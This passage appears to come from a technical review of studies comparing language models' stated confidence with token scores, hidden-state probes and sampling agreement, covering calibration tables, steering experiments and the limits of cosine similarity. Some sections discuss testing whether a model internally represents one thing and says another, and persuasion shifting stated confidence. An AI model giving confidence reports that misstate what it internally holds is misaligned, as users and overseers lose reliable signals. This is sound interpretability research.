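| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

The instruction-tuned models thus had a slightly higher correlation, though the difference could be chance, and clearly worse calibration. Their stated confidence and token scores had both become overconfident by about the same amount. In the same study, the base models' token scores averaged just under 0.6, with an ECE of 0.13 to 0.14. The instruction-tuned models' token scores averaged 0.88, with an ECE of 0.29, although their accuracy was no higher.

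The correlation tended to rise with model size in base models, but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how widely the scores range. Small base models repeat a few ratings, such as 8 and 10, while larger ones vary their ratings more. In large instruction-tuned models, the token score varies little because it is close to 1 on most questions.

Zhang and colleagues chose the example confidence scores in their prompts partly for the correlations they produced on three of the eight tasks, so the 0.135 may be slightly higher than a prompt chosen without looking at the results would give. When two examples in a prompt had the same score, the models' own ratings bunched together and the correlation fell.

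The study compared stated confidence with semantic entropy on two tasks without fixed options, reversing the entropy so that higher means more confident. For the Llama and Mistral models, the correlations on TriviaQA average 0.19 for base models and 0.40 for instruction-tuned ones. On CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage, they average −0.03 and 0.08. The prompts may have lowered these correlations, because they attached random confidence scores to the example answers, from which a model could learn that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

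### Raising stated confidence without grounding it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a conversation's tone affects the match. They added a remark to the prompts for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated all eight fixed-option tasks.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
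| Praise for earlier answers | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| An instruction to report the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant text all raised stated confidence slightly, by at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and lowered the correlation by a third to a half. The instruction to report probabilities did not significantly change either. Tone may not be the main cause, since irrelevant sentences such as "Square circles can run faster than triangles" raised confidence, on average, slightly more than criticism did. Any unexpected text before the question might have a similar effect.

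To find what predicts a good match, they fitted regressions to 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. The predictors included the model's family, size and training, the task, the accuracy, and the mean and spread of each signal. The spread of the stated scores, measured by their standard deviation, was a predictor in all three regressions. A rise of one standard deviation in this spread went with rises of 0.19 standard deviations in the correlation, 0.78 in the distance between the signals and 0.32 in cross-signal ECE. So when models varied their stated scores more, those scores ranked answers more like the token scores did, but the values of the two were further apart.

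Much of the second half of that result is arithmetic. For two signals with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ and correlation $r$,

$$\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2=(\bar x-\bar y)^2+s_x^2+s_y^2-2r\,s_x s_y$$

When $r$ is small, the last term can't offset the extra $s_x^2$. Suppose the means are equal, $s_y$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.135. Raising the spread of the stated scores from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the root-mean-square distance from 0.20 to 0.26, although the correlation is the same. Someone who compared models on distance alone would therefore prefer a model that always states 8 out of 10 over a model whose ratings carry a little information.

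The link between spread and correlation is less mechanical, but it helps explain why the measures don't always agree better in newer models. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the stated scores also fell, from 1.23 to 0.71 on the ten-point scale. Zhang and colleagues did not manipulate the spread directly, so their results don't show whether widening it would improve agreement.

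### A preregistered comparison of three signals

Ghosh and colleagues wrote down five hypotheses and the conditions for passing them before they ran their main experiment, whereas the researchers above could choose what to emphasize after seeing their data. The experiment tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and three sets of maths problems, with 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set. It compared stated confidence, a probe on the last token of the prompt, and agreement among ten samples, and most of the hypotheses failed.

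| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three formats of stated confidence correlate at 0.60 or more | Failed. Number and label: 0.126. Number and answer-or-pass: −0.069. Label and answer-or-pass: 0.247 |
| Sampling agreement is best calibrated, the probe next, stated confidence worst | Failed. The ECEs differed by at most 0.007, which could be chance |
| Disagreements fall into distinct types that depend on the question and recur across models and tasks | Not supported. The pattern did not recur |
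| The 7B base model and its chat version differ in how well their signals match | Not testable, because the base model used only two labels |
| Probes become informative at earlier layers for factual questions than for maths, and earlier in larger models | Weak support for the difference between tasks, none for size |

Over all the test questions, raw stated confidence and the probe had a correlation of 0.086. This is weak evidence that the models' stated confidence is unrelated to their hidden states, because an unstable rating would produce a low correlation whatever the hidden states contain. If two formats of stated confidence correlate at only 0.13 to 0.25, its reliability is probably about that low. By the attenuation formula, it could then hardly correlate with any other signal above the square root of those figures, or roughly 0.35 to 0.5.

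The correlation of 0.83 after separate calibration of each combination is no better guide, because it mostly reflects how much accuracy differed between combinations.

The comparison of usefulness is clearer. Average accuracy was 28% on the 842 test questions that had all three signals, so always forecasting 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
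|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the signals by ECE would reverse their order of usefulness for catching errors. Sampling agreement, the most informative of the three, took about ten times as much computation. Some of the resolution in every row probably comes from differences in difficulty between combinations, since each combination had its own calibration. The questions also come from only 10 of the 30 combinations.

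A cutoff can produce a finding, as in the test of the hypothesis about types of disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues split both signals at 0.5 and counted 90 questions with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, but only 9 with the reverse. This imbalance doesn't show that the models hedge too much. In eight of the nine combinations with usable data, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so the reverse category had to be empty. All 9 reverse cases came from one combination, and the other 90 cases came from two. Without the cutoff, stated confidence minus sampling agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The difference was unrelated to the question's length or to whether it contained a date, digits or several names.

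Probes could predict whether a model's samples would disagree from 7% of the way through the network on factual questions, but only from 28% on maths. The preregistered test of this gap used five layers and gave a borderline p-value of 0.052. A finer test with 21 layers gave 0.004, but Ghosh and colleagues designed it after seeing the first result. The gap also shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points when the grade-school arithmetic problems are excluded.

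In 9 of the 11 combinations with factual questions, the probe at that first informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question, so the early layers may reflect only the topic. But at its best layer, which was deeper in the network, the probe beat the word-based classifier in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. Picking the best of 21 layers inflates these margins somewhat, but the hidden states probably contain some information about the model's consistency beyond what is in the words of the question.

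### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* covers larger ones, including GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Four models first answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The token score, calibrated on separate questions, had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The models' confidence ratings had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 on a ten-label scale and 0.51 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 100. When a regression used all three measures to predict correctness, the ratings added almost nothing to the token score.

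Increasing model size did not remove the ceiling effect either. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence rating of 100, but its accuracy was at most about 50%.

In the same model, on a different benchmark, a linear probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the two ratings and the token score combined. The hidden state therefore gave no clear advantage over the combined outputs here, although in many other results a probe beats each output signal separately.

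With reasoning switched on, the token score no longer outperformed stated confidence overall. *Reported Confidence* gives results for both signals on seven combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four. Xi and colleagues found that stated confidence did better more consistently in two smaller reasoning models, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the token score.

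| Model and questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-14B, three other factual sets | 0.715 | 0.586 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.569 |
| Ministral-3-8B, three other factual sets | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The reversal is probably due more to a worse token score than to better ratings. Qwen3-14B got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, and its token score had an ECE of 0.251, which implies an average score of about 0.98. Ma and colleagues also found token scores close to 1 after reasoning. In *Reported Confidence*, correctness explained less than 1% of the variation in a typical reasoning model's token scores.

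Xi and colleagues' probes scored better than stated confidence on calibration, discrimination and Brier score in both models and on all four datasets. The probes also did better on multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.857 for the probe and 0.729 for stated confidence.

But the signals can agree and all be wrong when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders, and looked at the cases where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Every measure of confidence stayed high on these questions, with averages between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe's average was 0.67.

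### What depends on the method

Neither stated confidence nor the token score is better in general at separating right from wrong answers. Which works better depends on how the model responds and, as Kim and Kang showed for short answers, on the text that precedes the scored tokens.

| How the model answers | Signal with the better discrimination |
|---|---|
| Picks a lettered option without reasoning (*Reported Confidence*) | Token score |
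| Writes a short answer, scored in the prompt that produced it (Ni and colleagues; Kim and Kang) | Usually the token score |
| Writes a short answer, scored after the bare question (Kim and Kang) | Stated confidence |
| Reasons first, then answers factual questions (Xi and colleagues) | Stated confidence |
| Reasons first, mixed benchmarks (*Reported Confidence*) | Neither consistently |

Other studies have also found that probes outperform stated confidence. Mahaut and colleagues found this in Falcon and Mistral models, Xi and colleagues in reasoning models, and Kale in three domains, although the gains in mathematics were modest. However, in all three studies, only the probe had learned from labelled examples.

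Studies disagree on whether instruction tuning makes stated confidence agree better with token scores. Kumar and colleagues found that the correlation between the two rose from zero to 0.25 or more across three versions of GPT-3, and suggest that RLHF may be connected with the increase. Zhang and colleagues found only a small and uncertain difference across many pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Zhang's base models received two worked examples of how to give a rating, while GPT-3 received none, so GPT-3 may have improved partly because later versions were better at following the request for a rating.

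Results from small open models are a poor guide to the size of the correlation in larger ones. Within a single company's models, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.47. The instability that Ghosh and colleagues found between formats may also be worse in small models. In *Look It Up*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave closely matching replies to two wordings of the confidence question, but this was an easier test because both wordings asked for a number between 0 and 1. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison of numbers, labels and bets on models that strong.

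Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, is the largest model covered here that has had all three signals measured on its own answers. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the strongest commercial models because they don't have access to those models' hidden states.

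## Testing whether the signals move together when something is changed

Hard questions lower every signal, so a correlation across questions cannot show that two signals share an internal source. An intervention rules out question difficulty as the explanation by keeping the question the same and changing one thing, such as the user's next message or the hidden state at one token.

Two signals can respond differently to a change even if they have the same source. If stated confidence is already at 95%, a helpful document might raise the token score from 0.6 to 0.8 and leave the stated value unchanged, even if one internal quantity controls both. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether two tests measure one ability, and some use state-trace analysis, which plots the average of one measure against the average of the other, with one point for each experimental condition. If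 a single hidden variable controls both measures, and neither measure ever falls when the variable rises, all the points lie on one curve that never falls. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* explains that a plot that goes up and then down needs at least two hidden variables, unless a measure can fall when the variable rises. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, finding a condition that affects one measure but not the other is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that there is more than one hidden variable.

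### Changing the conversation

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had small open models answer short factual questions and then sent one of four follow-up messages. At both turns, Tran recorded the stated confidence, the token score (a geometric mean), P(True) and the output of a probe. Tran trained the probe to predict whether first-turn answers were right and did not refit it for the second turn. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions.

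| Follow-up message | Stated confidence | Token score | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Disputes the answer and suggests a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disputes the answer and supplies the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

After a plain request to answer again, accuracy hardly changed (59.5% to 57%), but stated confidence fell while the token and probe scores rose. Tran concludes that the four signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence.

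State-trace logic supports the narrower conclusion that one shared quantity could explain most of the differences between messages, if a second turn also shifts each signal for a separate reason. The messages rank in nearly the same order on all four signals, with the lowest value after the user suggests a wrong answer. The signals move in opposite directions only when the first turn is included as a condition. In a second turn, for example, an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat, which raises its token score whether or not the model has become surer of it.

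The rise in the probe's average score is partly an artefact. Tran computed these changes on the same questions used to train the probe, where it separated right from wrong first-turn answers perfectly. Wrong answers started with scores near 0, so almost any change in the hidden state would raise them. The model corrected none of the 81 wrong answers when asked again, yet their scores rose by 0.383 on average. This raises the average over all 200 questions by 0.155, which accounts for the entire rise.

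Tran then retrained the probe so that it never saw the test questions at either turn. On the training questions, the scores of answers that stayed wrong had risen in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On unseen questions, they rose clearly in only two of the six models. After a request to answer again, scores rose by 0.321 for Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 0.255 to 0.389) and 0.201 for Llama 3 8B (0.131 to 0.275). They rose by 0.067 for Qwen2-7B, with an interval that included zero, and fell for Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral and Phi-4.

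Tran interprets the remaining rise in the probe's score as a sign that Qwen2.5-7B is keeping its answer, whether or not the answer is true. But a probe trained on first-turn states may also measure something different later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a statement represented as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual a few turns later, and vice versa. Qwen2.5-7B's own decisions still carried some information about its errors. When Tran let it abstain at a third turn, it abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right.

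Persuasion also changed which signal looked best. The next table compares the signals before and after the user disputed the answer and suggested a wrong one. It covers the 195 questions with a readable stated confidence at both turns. The probe's values come from questions that were not used to train it.

| Signal | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
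| Token score | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

The lower ECE of stated confidence is not an improvement. Average stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. A model that always stated 0 would have an ECE equal to its accuracy, so its ECE would also have fallen, from 0.59 to 0.44. The changes in AUROC are harder to dismiss, but the answers also differ between the turns. The user's message turned about 30 right answers into wrong ones, so the table mixes changes in the model's confidence with changes in its answers.

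Tran's findings about the four signals are exploratory because the experiment was preregistered to test two other hypotheses. The first was that the probe would predict correctness after misleading persuasion better than stated confidence does. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's estimate, but stated confidence fell by 0.17. This fall appeared on all six datasets tested with Qwen2.5-7B but in no other model family, and in Phi-4 stated confidence rose after all four messages.

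Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, also found that the pattern depends on the model. They challenged models' views on 12 health claims and varied the source from an anonymous commenter to the World Health Organization. In two open models, they compared stated confidence with the entropy of the probabilities over seven possible stances. Openness to persuasion correlated with the gap between stated and token-level certainty in Qwen3.5-9B (0.18), but with the change in entropy instead in Llama 3.3 70B (0.19). Each correlation explains less than 4% of the variance, and they make no causal claim.

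### Asking the model to stand by its answer

A follow-up message can change the answer along with the confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran keeps the answer fixed and adds a decision. The model first answers a question and states its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then sees its answer again and chooses whether to send it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The main measure compares two AUROCs for the same signal:

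$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first is how well the signal separates answers the model later stands by from those it withholds. The difference for stated confidence on a ten-label scale ranged from +0.05 to +0.26, with a median of +0.13, in four models answering without reasoning on two sets of questions each. The median for calibrated token scores was +0.02. Four reasoning models gave similar results for stated confidence, with a positive difference in 15 of 16 combinations and a median of +0.16.

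A positive difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold, confidence will predict the decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness, because luck affects whether an answer is correct but not whether the model abstains. The part of stated confidence that the token score doesn't explain is therefore more informative. It predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but was at chance for correctness (0.49). The part of the token score that stated confidence doesn't explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

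Kumaran takes this to mean that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for it. However, an error in the model's estimate of correctness would produce the same pattern. Suppose this internal estimate is the sum of real evidence and an error, which might arise because some wordings look familiar. Suppose also that the model bases its stated confidence on the estimate and later abstains when the estimate is low. Removing the evidence leaves the error, which predicts whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct. If evidence and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model abstains on half the questions, the error alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for predicting abstention and 0.50 for predicting correctness.

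Evidence from hidden states supports the link between rating and decision. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the token just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. The three output-based signals together reached about 0.82. A probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68, so most of this information appeared after the model had answered.

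### Changing the activations

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model computes its stated confidence only when asked for it, or computes it while finishing the answer and stores it to retrieve later. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence rating. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have stored something there that it later uses.

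| Intervention in Gemma 3 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a high- or low-confidence vector (steering) | Stated confidence moved in the expected direction, most strongly at layers 21–25 for the line break and 30–35 for the colon |
| Erase the answer's content, then restore the original state at one token (patching) | The line break restored part of the stated confidence, and the colon restored nearly all of it in late layers |
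| Replace the state with an average over many questions (noising) | Partial disruption at both tokens |
| Insert the line-break state from another question (swapping) | Stated confidence moved towards that of the other question |

The swaps are the most informative because the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Whether the rating rose or fell depended on how confident the model had been about the other question. If the line break stored only the content of an answer, inserting a state from any other question would have disrupted the rating equally.

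To trace the information's route, the researchers blocked attention between tokens. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the first token of the rating in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking its direct attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, possibly because the information travelled through the extra tokens in between. Most of the findings held on two more datasets and in two other models, one of which reasons before it answers.

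The hidden state just before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. Changing that state left stated confidence unchanged, and Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates its answer separately from generating it. The result rules out a direct route from that state to stated confidence, but both signals could still draw on the same earlier processing of the question. The interventions that did change stated confidence came after the answer, so they could not have changed its token score whether or not the signals share a source. To test whether the signals move together, a researcher has to intervene before the answer and then score the same answer text.

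In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues used a vector built from hidden states to steer Gemma 3 27B's decision to abstain. They took the average hidden state on 25 questions where the model's best option was much more probable than abstaining, and subtracted the average on 25 where it was only slightly more probable. Adding the vector made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. But the two groups also differed in how close the model was to abstaining, which had an average probability of 0.12 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. A vector built this way would probably change abstention even if the model had no separate representation of confidence.

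*Reported Confidence* makes a finer distinction in Gemma 4 31B. It compares a vector $v$ that separates high from low stated confidence with a vector $u$ that separates high from low token scores, and removes from $v$ the part that lies along $u$:

$$v_{\perp}=v-\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

Steering towards low confidence along $v_\perp$ increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model already seldom abstained. The corresponding part of $u$ also changed abstention. In Gemma 3 27B, the two original vectors pointed in such similar directions that Kumaran did not try to separate them. So how separable the signals look can differ even between two generations of one model family.

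### Steering stated confidence towards a probe

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used steering to make stated confidence follow a probe's output. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly in versions without chat training. To build a steering vector, they asked each question under 11 framings, ranging from telling the model it was probably wrong to telling it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of replies with stated confidence below 25% from that of replies with stated confidence above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions.

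On competition maths, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering. Strong negative steering with the vector lowered it to 18%, and strong positive steering raised it to 86%. Vectors built on maths problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions. But the framings told the model how cautious to be, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

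The full method has four steps:

1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates how often the model will answer the question correctly.
2. A calibration curve, fitted on separate questions, corrects the estimate.
3. A second curve gives the steering strength that produces this level of stated confidence on average.
4. The model rates its confidence 50 times under that steering, without solving the problem, and the ratings are averaged.

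| Model, competition maths | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar's experiment shows that the probe's estimates are good and that steering can transmit them to the model's stated confidence. The table doesn't establish their conclusion that the models have the information they need for a calibrated rating but fail to use it when they state one. The information reaches the stated number through the researchers' probe and curves, and the same procedure could make the model state any other target, including a random one, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have used the information without help.

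### Orthogonal directions can carry the same information

Miao and Ungar also compared the weight vectors of two linear probes, one trained to predict accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Between the probes' vectors, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which they interpret as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately.

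A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a hidden state has two features, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation across questions is 0.9. Probe A reads only the first feature and has weights (1, 0). Probe B reads only the second and has weights (0, 1). The cosine is 0, but the outputs of the two probes have a correlation of 0.9. In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the outputs is

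$$\operatorname{corr}(w_A\cdot h,\;w_B\cdot h)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The correlation between the outputs equals the cosine between the weights only when the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Weights with a high cosine can also have uncorrelated outputs. If the features are uncorrelated but the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second, the weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.

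In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize true statements or honest answers in one domain and tested them in others. The formula above, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100 of them. Most entries in a probe's weight vector therefore hardly affect its output, yet the ordinary cosine counts them all equally. We would also expect a near-zero cosine by chance, since two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

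The similarity between two directions also depends on how a researcher finds them. In the two-feature example, subtracting the average features at low values of A from those at high values gives a vector proportional to (1, 0.9), because the second feature tends to rise with the first. The same method gives a vector proportional to (0.9, 1) for B. These two vectors have a cosine of 0.99, although the regression weights for the same data have a cosine of 0.

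The published results show the same kind of gap. In Gemma 4, the weights of the probes for correctness and for the decision to abstain had a cosine of −0.01, while the mean-difference vectors for token scores and stated confidence had cosines between 0.35 and 0.48. These are different pairs of quantities, but the contrast is still a reason not to compare cosines across methods. For a single set of quantities, *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets near-zero cosines between six probes as structural independence, although one component explains 68% to 97% of the variance in the corresponding mean differences.

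Regression weights can also poorly predict the effects of steering. Without regularization, the weight on a principal direction of the data is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a direction with little variance can get a large weight even if its covariance is small. For example, a direction with a covariance of 0.01 and a variance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets 0.5. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyzes these weights to explain why unregularized probes find directions that don't behave as expected under intervention. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it, unless both vectors have lengths near 1.

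Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. Two of their checks don't answer it. The angles between the sets were close to those between random sets, but angles have the same weakness as cosines. Miao and Ungar also removed all the accuracy directions and found that stated confidence remained 96% to 99% as predictable as before. This could happen even if the two quantities were strongly correlated, since removing A's feature in the two-feature example would leave B perfectly predictable despite the correlation of 0.9.

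Their other two checks are more convincing. Canonical correlation analysis finds the combinations of accuracy directions and confidence directions whose outputs correlate most strongly. The highest correlation was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other. In the example, these figures would be 0.9 and 81%. So the two kinds of information seem to overlap little in these data. But accurate probes for two weakly related targets will always have weakly related outputs, so this result may only reflect how poorly these small models' ratings predict their accuracy.

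The shift from +0.26 to −0.63 is harder to interpret. These are cosines between mean-difference vectors for stated confidence and accuracy, the first from a prompt that asks only for a rating and the second from a joint prompt that asks for a rating and then a solution. Miao and Ungar call the change "reasoning contamination", but they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. At most, the expectation of having to solve the problem could have caused the change. Mean differences also depend heavily on the features that vary most. If the model gave long problems higher ratings under the joint prompt but solved fewer of them, problem length alone could make the cosine negative.

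### Evidence for separate sources

Steering experiments on reasoning models show directly that nearly orthogonal directions can affect the same behaviour. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied what three 32-billion-parameter models do after they propose an answer in their reasoning. A model may stop there or backtrack, often with a word such as "Wait". The researchers built one vector from high and low stated confidence, and another from final and earlier proposals. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.028.

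Even so, steering along the confidence vector changed the probability of backtracking about as much as steering along the commitment vector did. The difference in that probability between positive and negative steering was 0.59 for the confidence vector and 0.56 for the commitment vector in Olmo 3, 0.65 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, and 0.74 and 0.81 in a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. But the commitment vector changed stated confidence much less than the confidence vector did, by 0.6 to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.3 to 6.1. This may be partly because the commitment vector acts close to the output. In Olmo 3, it directly raised the probability of the token that ends the reasoning.

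A single variable could also produce an asymmetry like this if one signal stays flat over part of that variable's range, so the asymmetry alone does not show that there are two sources. Two interventions with opposite patterns, as in these invented results, would be stronger evidence.

| Condition | Stated confidence | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steering along direction A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
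| Steering along direction B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A single hidden variable could explain either steered row alone, but not both, because stated confidence is higher under A than under B while the token score is lower. A curve relating the two measures would have to fall somewhere to pass through both points.

For a fair comparison, the researcher has to steer before the answer, keep its text fixed and measure both signals under both directions. Both signals should start near the middle of their scales, so each can rise or fall. Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much any disturbance would change the signals, and using several steering strengths shows whether the changes are gradual. The Gemma 4 experiment comes closest to this design because it has a direction specific to each signal, but it measured abstention rather than the two signals.

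Steering can also push a model into states it rarely reaches on its own, so a direction that controls a signal under steering may have little effect on it in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues checked this by measuring how far unsteered hidden states lay along their confidence vector. This position correlated with whether the model stopped at that answer in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64), but not in the distilled model (0.00), even though steering worked in all three.

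## Explaining a disagreement, and what training for agreement changes

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 in an answer, and a probe on its hidden state puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.40. Several possible explanations for this gap are simpler than the hidden state containing information about the answer's correctness that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, and most of them are easier to test.

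### An order of checks

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement fault | The gap shrinks or disappears when the researcher repeats the measurement another way | Read a sample of replies by hand, ask for the rating in a second format, run the probe's controls |
| Different targets | Each signal predicts its own event better than the other signal's event | Score both signals against both events |
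| Different calibration | The signals rank the answers alike, but their values differ | Calibrate both on separate questions and compare again |
| Too little spread | One signal is nearly constant, but a finer reading of it is not | Read the probabilities of all possible ratings, or average repeated ratings |
| Different information | The signals together predict errors better than either does alone | Fit a combination on separate questions |
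| The model represents one thing and says another | The model has the information when it rates its answer and uses it elsewhere, but not in the rating | Change the information inside the model and see which behaviours follow |

The order matters because an early problem can look like a later one. If a program misreads some ratings, the two signals will seem to contain different information. If a model always states 95%, any working probe will seem to reveal knowledge that the model withholds.

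A difference in calibration alone is the most harmless kind of disagreement. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied comes close to this, since its stated confidence and the probe differed in calibration but not in AUROC. However, two signals with equal AUROCs can still rank the answers differently, because each could go wrong on different questions. They differ only in calibration if their values match on each question once both are calibrated.

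Recalibration can't help when nearly every rating is the same, but using the probabilities of all the possible ratings may. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, rated their answers with one of five labels. The most likely label was "very high" on nearly every sample. The useful information was in the probabilities of all five labels, so two answers with the same most likely label could still have different expected values. If the expected value separates right from wrong answers as well as the probe does, the rating format was discarding the information, and that is enough to explain the disagreement.

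The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the probe finds information that the rating lacks. If the signals only draw on different information, most contradictions should occur where at least one signal indicates uncertainty, and each signal should be right in some of them. If the model represents one thing and says another, there should be many contradictions in which neither signal indicates uncertainty and the probe is right. These contradictions should persist under better prompts, and the model's other decisions, such as whether to bet on the answer, should match the probe's output.

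### Probes against direct queries in 2023

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorted disagreements this way for two early models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Earlier work had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers had compared the difference to lying.

Every question had two possible answers. For a query, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state after the question and an answer, trained to predict whether that answer was right. They also combined the two:

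$$p_{\text{combined}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{query}}$$

and chose the weight $\lambda$ on 500 validation questions. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions (here with one wrong option), and CREAK contains true and false claims by crowdworkers.

| Questions and model | Query | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
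| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
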